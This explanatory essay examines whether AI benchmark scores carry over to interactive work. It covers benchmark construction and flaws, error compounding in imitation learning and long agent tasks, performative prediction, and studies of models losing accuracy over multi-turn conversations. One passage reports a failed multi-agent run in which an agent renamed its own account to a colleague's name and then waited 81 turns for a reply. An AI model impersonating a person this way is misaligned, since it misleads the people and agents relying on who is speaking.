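# Whether AI Benchmark Scores Transfer to Real Tasks That Involve Feedback and Other People

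## What a benchmark score measures and what "transfer" means

An AI benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Developers report benchmark scores when they announce new models, and buyers use the scores to choose between models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, points out that the EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal.

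In many benchmarks, nothing changes while the system works out its answer. But in much real work, a customer may leave out the important detail, a colleague may object, or a command may alter files that the next command needs. Knowing where benchmark scores come from helps in judging how well they predict results in such work.

### How two benchmarks turn answers into a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

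To score a model on MMLU, the tester shows it up to five solved examples and then a new question that ends with the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the tester takes the most probable letter as its answer. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. *Position* (2026) describes a later version in which the model writes out its choice instead. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess, because they lacked human results for some of the exams. Several models have since passed 90%, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

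One of the medical questions describes a 33-year-old man after surgery for thyroid cancer, gives his calcium, albumin and hormone levels, and asks which damaged blood vessel explains them. Someone has already examined the patient, ordered the right blood tests and worked out that a damaged vessel is the thing to look for. Choosing the right answer still takes medical knowledge, but it takes no skill at getting facts from a patient.

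SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 tasks, each taken from a real, resolved problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and it edits the code. The tester then runs two groups of unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. The agent never sees these tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group passed before and must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. The score is the share of tasks for which every test in both groups passes.

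"Verified" means that software developers checked the tasks. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the older, larger SWE-bench, with three developers assigned to each task. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks based on their objections, often because the report was too vague or the tests would have rejected valid solutions. The same model, GPT-4o, scored 16% on the old set and 33.2% on the new one. Some of that increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

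In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the cleaned set as well. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests look for a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair under any other name fails. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory.

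So the errors run in both directions. Bad tests hide ability and remembered answers fake it. These are ordinary faults of measurement, they have nothing to do with feedback or other people, and they would need fixing even if all work consisted of isolated puzzles. (Whether a project's own maintainers would accept a patch that passes is a separate matter again.)

### Static tests, interactive tests and feedback loops

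A static test uses inputs that its designers fix in advance, so nothing the system does changes them. MMLU is static because a wrong answer to one question does not change the next question.

In an interactive test, the system's outputs change what it meets next. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, add that this dependence has to matter for the evaluation. A conversation whose prompts were all written in advance is therefore a static test, even if it runs to ten turns and is often mistaken for an interactive one. A short task with a tool can be interactive if the tool's result changes what the system has to deal with afterwards.

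SWE-bench Verified is in between. Each task always starts from the same code, but the agent explores and edits a working copy, so what it finds depends on what it has done. Nobody else changes that code while the agent works, and the agent can't ask the author of the problem report any questions. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, observe that in many benchmarks only the agent's own actions change the environment, which leaves out most of what they call organizational difficulty, the difficulty that comes from depending on other people and their work.

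A test can therefore use a fixed list of tasks without being static. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models. The share with an interactive element rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026. In both periods, about 95% used a fixed collection of tasks or starting points. A language model labeled the papers and Wang did not measure its accuracy, so the large shift is more reliable than the exact percentages.

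Interaction matters here because it creates feedback loops, in which a system's output alters its own later inputs. Loops differ in what carries the effect back to the system, and it is useful to distinguish them.

- **The environment reacts within a task.** An agent deletes a file, and a program that needed the file crashes a minute later. This loop can hurt, because one early mistake spoils everything downstream. It can also help, because the error message gives the agent a chance to repair the damage, a chance that no multiple-choice exam offers.
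- **A person reacts within a task.** A patient gets a vague answer from a chatbot and gives up, or mentions the wrong symptom, or argues. With a person in the middle there are two scores to keep track of: the model-alone score, for which the model gets the whole task directly, and the person-with-model score, which is what the person achieves with the model's help. Many interactive tests replace the person with a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, patient or colleague.
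- **A released system changes the data on which its makers later train or judge it.** A hiring algorithm learns about the skills of the people whom the company hired and never about the rest.

The hiring case comes from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which also describes a more harmful loop in speech recognition. The product works badly for people with non-native accents, and some of them stop using it. The developer then collects data mainly from native speakers, so the next version may work even worse for everyone else. Accuracy among the remaining users can look fine throughout. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it forecasts. A test before release can at most simulate this influence, because the data that would show it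 do not exist yet. Pagan and colleagues stress that feedback loops are not inherently bad and that some reduce a bias.

### Level, ranking and trend

"The benchmark transfers" can mean three different things. Transfer of level means the score itself carries over, so a system that scores 80% on the test would score about 80% on the job. Transfer of ranking means the order of systems carries over, so the best system on the test is also the best at work. Transfer of trend means the rate of improvement carries over.

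The table below is invented. A company releases one model a year for three years and tries each on a static test and in three kinds of work. The numbers are percentages of tasks done well.

| | Static test | Claims desk | Help line | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (first year) | 70 | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| Model B (second year) | 75 | 45 | 41 | 71 |
| Model C (third year) | 80 | 50 | 42 | 82 |
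| Gain from A to C | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

At the claims desk, the level differs from the static test by 30 points, but the order of the models and the yearly gain match it exactly. On the help line, only the order matches. Each new model is better than the last, but by so little that customers might not notice. In tutoring, the level is within four points of the static test and the overall gain matches, but replacing Model A with Model B on the basis of the static test made the results slightly worse.

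Which claim matters depends on the decision. A buyer who has already decided to purchase a model needs the ranking. A hospital deciding whether to use any model with its patients needs the level. Someone forecasting how soon AI will do a given job needs the trend.

Benchmarks have so far been most reliable for ranking models, and the evidence for this comes mostly from image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was that field's main benchmark for years. When researchers built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude from this and similar studies that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be right.

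In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt doubts that the same holds for language models. Outsiders do not know what text each model was trained on, so one model may score higher only because its training prepared it better for the test. And when a benchmark averages many different tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that existing benchmarks give conflicting rankings even when they target similar skills. They propose giving every model the same training on the task before testing it.

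The ImageNet studies compare one static test with another, so they don't show whether models' ranking changes when people interact with them. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) offers early evidence that it may. None of 20 static tests of models that process speech and sound ranked the models exactly as users did after interacting with them. Exact agreement is a strict standard, and some of the tests came much closer than others.

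Progress over time is hard to study with a single benchmark. Once every leading model scores above 90% on MMLU, for example, the test cannot show further progress. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general capability. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. It gives each AI model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and uses the models that took several of the same benchmarks to put all the results on one scale. Good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's number most. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between models are meaningful. The index can track progress after individual benchmarks no longer can, but it shares their other weaknesses, including that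 developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Nobody can measure "reasoning" directly, so test makers have to pick a task and a scoring rule to stand in for it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, as an example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems briefly, and an answer is scored as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but less clear as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

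Validity depends more on the claim being made from a score than on the test itself, which is also how Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it. A score of 80% on a clean set of programming tasks could be decent evidence that an agent can repair isolated bugs, but poor evidence that it could do a programmer's job.

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark designers handle this. They began with 46,114 articles, none later than 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 experts selected 445 of those and coded each on 21 questions.

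Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though almost half of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers cannot tell whether a two-point lead on the others is due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of validity, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, which is the figure most relevant to transfer. The paper's eight recommendations include defining the target, keeping unrelated skills out of the score, checking for leaked answers and defending the choice of task.

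The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people coded a sample of 46, their agreement was only moderate. The review also relies on what designers wrote about their benchmarks. A benchmark with no published defense could still predict real results well, but confirming that would require comparing its scores with those results.

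Such comparisons rely on a few statistical tools. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without an AI model, so the groups differ only by chance and by whether they use the model. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and a wide interval leaves the true value quite uncertain. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together.

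One common correlation for rankings equals 1 minus twice the share of model pairs whose order flips. In *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, a value of about 0.86 corresponds to 7% of pairs flipping. In the invented table, tutoring flips one pair out of three, which gives 0.33. The claims desk and the help line both score 1 on this measure and on the ordinary correlation, even though claims desk scores are 30 points below the static test and the help line shows only a fifth of the progress.

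## Theory: why feedback can break the link between test error and real error

A system that gets 1% of the questions wrong on a static test might also get 1% of the steps wrong in a real task, or it might get nearly all of them wrong. Theory can explain both outcomes, through results about systems that learn by copying an expert, tasks in which many steps must all succeed, and forecasts that change people's behavior.

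### How one error leads to more

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert, using recordings of what the expert did in each situation. A static test uses more such recordings and counts how often the system picks the expert's action. For example, a car might learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver hardly ever drifts onto the shoulder, so the recordings contain little about getting back onto the road. If the car makes a small steering error and drifts, it has had little training for that situation and will probably err again. The static test misses this problem because its recordings also come from the careful driver, so they contain few situations in which the car has drifted.

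Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert gets into. Each step gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Ross and Bagnell assume nothing about how the learner behaves once it has left the expert's path, so their proof must cover the worst case.

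The learner's chances of making an error at each step add up to Tε over a whole run, so the chance that it has left the path by any particular step is at most Tε. Each of the T steps has a cost of at most 1, so the total extra cost is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, we would predict from the static test one bad step per run (Tε = 1), but the bound allows all 100 steps to be bad. A learner can reach this bound by always getting the first step wrong and copying the expert perfectly in the other 99 situations. Its average error rate on the static test is 1%, but if it can't recover from that first mistake, all 100 steps go wrong in every run. If the risk of a first mistake is instead 1% at every step, and no run recovers, about 37 of the 100 steps go wrong on average.

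Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite another example. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction to go on. For a 1% error rate and 100 items, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes. (Language models also read their own earlier output as they write, and researchers have tested what their own errors do to them.)

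The bound improves if ε is the error rate in situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The learner makes about Tε mistakes and each adds at most u, so the extra cost is at most uTε. With the same numbers as before, the bound is 1 if u = 1 and 5 if u = 5. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as when the car goes off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is again 100. So a 1% error rate on the road can guarantee much more than a 1% error rate on recordings, but it guarantees little where mistakes are irreversible.

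Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. In each round, the learner acts, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner trains on these answers together with all the earlier ones. With enough data and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting learners comes within a constant of the uTε bound, where ε is the error rate of the best rule the learner could have used on all the situations collected. If no rule available to the learner copies the expert well in those situations, ε stays high and the method helps little.

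### Is the worst case typical?

The T² bound is a worst case, and later work has identified conditions under which imitation does better. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners trained only from recordings of the expert. They scored the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, as is usual in training language models. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one rule throughout and can represent the expert's rule exactly. The number of recordings the learner needs then grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward for a run also has a fixed maximum, the number need not grow with T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitation worse.

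This result is about how much training data is needed. If all we know about a finished system is that it picks the expert's action in 99% of recorded situations, the best guarantee is still T²ε.

The problem can be much worse for robots, whose actions, such as steering angles, can often take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with such actions, a learner's error when it acts can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. The proof covers learners whose actions change smoothly with the situation and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on it. The problem eases if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations. In simulations, having the learner choose several actions at a time also helped.

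There is less evidence for language-model agents, and it is newer. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that the situations agents and experts got into grew more different as a run went on, which is the mechanism Ross and Bagnell described. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applied a version of DAgger to small programming agents and found consistent gains on tasks held out from training.

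But an agent that drifts off the expert's path can sometimes recover. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examined a training method in which a stronger model, the teacher, scores the actions of a weaker one, the student. The experimenters let the teacher take over late in the student's runs, at the points where the two disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the student had. The bound's u was therefore often smaller than the worst case, at least for a more capable agent.

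### Long chains of steps, and what repair does to them

A simpler model applies to any agent, not just one that copies an expert, when every step of a task has to go right. If each of N steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95^20 = 0.358). A system can therefore do each step as well on the job as on a single-step test and still fail almost two tasks in three.

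Feedback can greatly raise the success rate if the agent uses it to notice and fix errors. If the agent repairs four in five errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20 = 0.818). Multiplying static scores together leaves out these repairs, so it can badly understate what an agent can do.

Checking can also do damage, because a checker may "correct" something that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, puts both effects into one formula for the success rate per step:

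p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of errors that the checker catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the agent then fixes. Similarly, f is the share of correct steps that the checker wrongly flags, and b is the share of those wrongly flagged steps that the agent then breaks. Checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. When p is high, there are far more correct steps to break than errors to fix, so even a small f matters.

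A repair rate of four in five is generous. Dastidar studied his company's own product, Leni, which edits spreadsheets, recalculates them in a separate program and uses a small trained model to look for discrepancies. It caught about 20% of failing tasks and fixed about 75% of those, so it repaired about 15% of all failing tasks. No false alarm made a correct spreadsheet worse. Checking fixed 6 of 400 tasks, but only 2 when the large model that had written the spreadsheet did the checking. These numbers are very small and come from a vendor, though they fit with earlier findings that models are bad at checking their own work.

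Agents can also recover from errors without a separate checker. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents operating a computer recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors, and agents on web tasks recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors. When an agent on the computer tasks visibly recognized its error, it recovered within two more steps 73.3% of the time.

The table applies these repair rates to the invented 20-step task. The measured rates come from very different systems, and Dastidar's is a rate per task rather than per step, so the last column is only an illustration.

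| Share of errors repaired | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| 15% (Dastidar's spreadsheet checker) | 95.8% | 42% |
| 33% (web tasks in *When to Intervene?*) | 96.6% | 50% |
| 55% (computer tasks in *When to Intervene?*) | 97.7% | 63% |
| 80% (assumed) | 99.0% | 82% |

If the checker in the second row also flagged 4% of correct steps and broke a quarter of those, success over 20 steps would fall to 34%, slightly worse than with no checking.

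Agents sometimes fail to repair an error because they ignore the evidence against it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In a run from a separate set of records, an agent that was supposed to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because the 95 runs exclude any in which an agent noticed its error and finished the job, we can't use them to estimate how often agents act on such evidence.

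Wang and colleagues also calculate how much repairing errors helps, using a model that separates an error from a permanent failure. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never repair errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If agents have a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% do. The percentages are illustrative, but in this model long-run survival depends mainly on recovery.

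Some tasks also allow a system to prevent errors before they take effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that asks a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. If each vote is right 95% of the time and only one wrong answer is possible, a lead of three votes raises success over 20 steps from 36% to 99.7%. This works only if the votes' errors are independent and the system can try each step several times before acting on it. For example, an agent can compare five drafts of an email to a customer, but only before it sees how the customer responds.

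The chain model's assumption that errors are independent is a weak point. Wang and colleagues cite a GPT-4 programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Either a failed edit makes later failures more likely, or failed edits are more common on hard tasks. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that introduces errors deliberately.

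### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain model to data from the research organization METR on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, measured by the time they take a human. Ord proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each human-minute of a task. Under this assumption, an agent completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), where the half-life h is the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success. For example, an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

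The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% length was 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. At 99% reliability, the predicted length is less than one minute. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He cautioned that other kinds of tasks might not follow the same pattern.

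In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra number, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. In Hamilton's fit, k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. This means agents would do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the half-life model predicts.

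Ord had raised a problem with that conclusion in a footnote the year before. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on the hard ones and four hours on the easy ones. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks overall. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would complete 20% of two-hour tasks (45% squared). It instead completes 36%, because nearly all its successes at both lengths are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall over time, although it is constant within every task.

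Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this is a general limitation. A curve of success against task length with the shape that such fits have usually found is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Running each task several times helps, but only if the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. For gpt-oss-20b, extending the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

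The models tested were small and did arithmetic without tools. Still, the finding casts doubt on the simplest way to predict performance on long tasks, which is to measure p on short tasks and raise it to a power, because p may be lower inside a longer task.

Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length that agents can handle at 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20. Both estimates are therefore of little use to someone who needs an agent to be that reliable.

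### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The effects described so far happen within a single task. Performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues' theory of forecasts that influence outcomes, covers the larger feedback loop that starts after a model is released.

Imagine a walk-in clinic that starts to publish a daily forecast of how many patients will come. When the forecast is high, some people stay home to avoid the wait. Suppose that

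arrivals = 100 − 0.5 × published forecast.

Before the clinic published forecasts, 100 people came every day. A model trained on those records forecasts 100 and makes no errors on any static test made from them. Then the clinic publishes the forecast, and 50 people come. The clinic retrains the model on the new data and publishes 50, and 75 people come. The next forecasts are 75, 62.5 and 68.75. Each round halves the forecast's distance from about 66.7, the only forecast that comes true when the clinic publishes it.

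In the general theory, θ stands for the model's settings, which in this example are just the number it forecasts, and D(θ) stands for the distribution of data that results once people react to the model. In ordinary machine learning, the data do not depend on θ. The performative risk of a model is its average error on D(θ). Measured by squared error, the forecast of 100 has an error of 0 on the old records and a performative risk of 50², or 2,500.

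A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

s < γ/β.

The sensitivity s is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. (The paper calls this ε, but here ε is the error rate.) γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure around its lowest point, and β is the maximum rate at which its slope changes when the model or the data change. For squared error both equal 2, so the condition is s < 1. The clinic has s = 0.5 and converges. If arrivals were 100 minus the whole forecast, s would be 1. The clinic would publish 100 and see nobody, then publish 0 and see 100 people, and its forecasts would keep alternating forever.

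That endless swing depends on retraining only on the latest data. If the clinic instead forecasts the average number of arrivals since release, it publishes 100, then 0, then 50, and from then on 50 people come each time. More generally, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight will reach performative stability, however the data respond to the model.

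Both results assume that the same model always produces the same data. Real patients might stop trusting the forecast after a bad week, so the data could change even if the clinic kept the same model.

A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that considers a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The prediction then looks correct. A sepsis alert can instead look wrong if doctors act on it and prevent the illness.

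Even the model with the lowest performative risk can make forecasts that don't match the true chances. In another of their examples, with numbers filled in, an event has a 70% chance by default, and predicting a higher chance makes it somewhat more likely. A forecast of 72.2% is stable because it matches the chance it produces. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the true chance is then only 72.5%, because the exaggeration makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict. A low error after release can therefore mean that a system has made people more predictable, which may or may not be good for them.

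None of this theory shows how large the effects are in practice. The clinic's 0.5 is invented, and its old records could not have supplied the real number. Perdomo and colleagues had the same difficulty when they simulated loan applicants who change their applications to get a better score from a bank's model. They took the applicants' details from real credit data but had to assume how strongly applicants would react. A static test also cannot measure the damage from one mistake in imitation learning or the repair rate in a chain of steps. Estimating any of these numbers requires letting the system act and recording what happens next.

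## Paired tests: the same task posed as a fixed question and as an interaction

A paired test gives an AI system the same task twice, once as a fixed question and once in a setting that reacts to what the system does. If the scores differ and nothing else changed between the two versions, the interaction is the likely cause.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving car researchers encountered this problem years before chatbots became common. An easy way to test a driving model is to show it recordings of human driving and measure how far its steering differs from the human's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared this steering error with how well the same models drove in a simulator. Two models with the same error could drive very differently. Better-chosen recordings and a better error measure made the static test considerably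 more useful.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan, a large set of real drives that researchers can also turn into simulations. The model that best predicted where the human driver went used the middle of the lane ahead and no information about other traffic. This can work on a recording because the human driver has already dealt with the other cars. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that models could score well on another popular set of recordings by relying mostly on the car's own speed and motion.

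Newer driving tests therefore simulate some of the consequences of the model's driving. Bench2Drive (2024) has the model drive in a simulator among other traffic. NAVSIM (2024) is a compromise that needs less computation. It calculates where the model's planned path would take the car over the next few seconds and checks for problems such as collisions. In its original form, the other cars still follow their recorded paths regardless of what the tested car does.

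### One request spread over several messages

The best-known paired test for language models is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which splits tasks from existing benchmarks into small pieces. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first message of the split version asks only how long Jay will take to get ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the speed, the target and the melting rate. A model that answers as soon as it has the speed and the target will give three hours, but the right answer is five because eight snowballs melt every hour.

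GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had all the pieces of the original request, revealed at most one per message and reworded it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could guess wrong several times and still get full credit. The 600 tasks included Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three forms: the original request, all the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces one at a time.

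Models given the list scored 95.1% as well as they did with the original, so the rewording did little harm. When the models received one piece at a time, every model got worse at every kind of task, and the average score fell by 39%.

Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had lost ability or consistency. They measured aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On the same task, a model's best and worst runs differed by about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but a user who tried it once was much less likely to get a good answer. Turning down the randomness in the models' word choice hardly helped, and splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

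How well the ranking held up depended on the task. By a count of the model pairs in the results, giving the request in pieces switched the order of about 8% of pairs on Python functions and about 28% on commands for other software. On the commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B by 97.8 to 95.0 when both got the whole request at once, but lost by 36.3 to 71.0 when they got it one piece at a time. Nine of the 15 models scored between 94 and 99 on the commands when given the whole request, so a lead there meant very little.

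*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) repeated the design with systems that look up documents before they answer. Handa and Azad split 750 questions into clues and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations. One clue, for example, was that something was created by whoever voices the character Glenn Quagmire. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the clues so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. Of the seven search methods, the one that did best on single questions lost the most points in conversation but still came first, so the static test would have been a good basis for choosing it. Handa and Azad conclude that quality on single questions does not predict how well a method copes with conversation, which is true only of the size of the losses.

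### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models in October and found that spreading a task over several messages cut accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Programming was again the exception. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 got at least 85% of programming tasks right in every kind of conversation tested, while models lost more accuracy on database queries, software commands and math. This is probably partly because developers have put a lot of work into programming assistants that hold long conversations.

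Training can also reduce the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that closed 75% to 100% of the gap on math problems for several small models, although the smallest one got worse at single questions. The 39% figure is therefore a poor estimate for future models. A developer who trains for split requests may remove most of the gap without changing the model's score on the original benchmark.

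### How a model's own mistakes mislead it

Laban and colleagues traced much of the loss to models that answered too early, filled in missing facts with guesses and then held on to those guesses. In one experiment that shows the effect, the simulated user ended the usual split conversation with a message restating every piece. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 on the list version, which contained the same information. The 14-point difference must therefore come from what was already in the conversation.

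A model's own earlier replies are part of what misleads it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that scores on split math problems partly recovered when the experimenters deleted the model's previous answers from the conversation.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's errors make later errors more likely. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a table that gives a number for each word, and at every step it looks up some words and adds their numbers to a running total. The experimenters edited the record of earlier steps to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got later steps wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided it.

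That last result seems to conflict with Laban and colleagues' finding that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got as lost as the others. In the adding task, though, the model has all the information it needs at each step and can work out the right answer if it ignores the bad record. In a split conversation, the facts are missing at first, and more thinking cannot supply them. The reasoning models also wrote replies about a third longer, which gave them more room for wrong assumptions.

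### How large is the loss among real users?

The split conversations can't answer this. Laban and colleagues say themselves that their conversations do not represent real ones, and they present the simulation as a way to study models rather than users. They suspect that real losses are larger, because their simulated user always provides every fact in the end and never wanders off the subject. There are also reasons to expect smaller losses. Many people put most of the facts in their first message. A person may also notice a wrong answer and object, while the simulated user just passed on the next fact. (How closely simulated users resemble people is a research subject of its own.)

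### Users who change their minds

In a split request, the task stays the same throughout. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* also had the simulated user propose a change partway through. Accuracy fell by another 5.6 points when the user went ahead with the change, and by 8.1 points when the user kept the original request.

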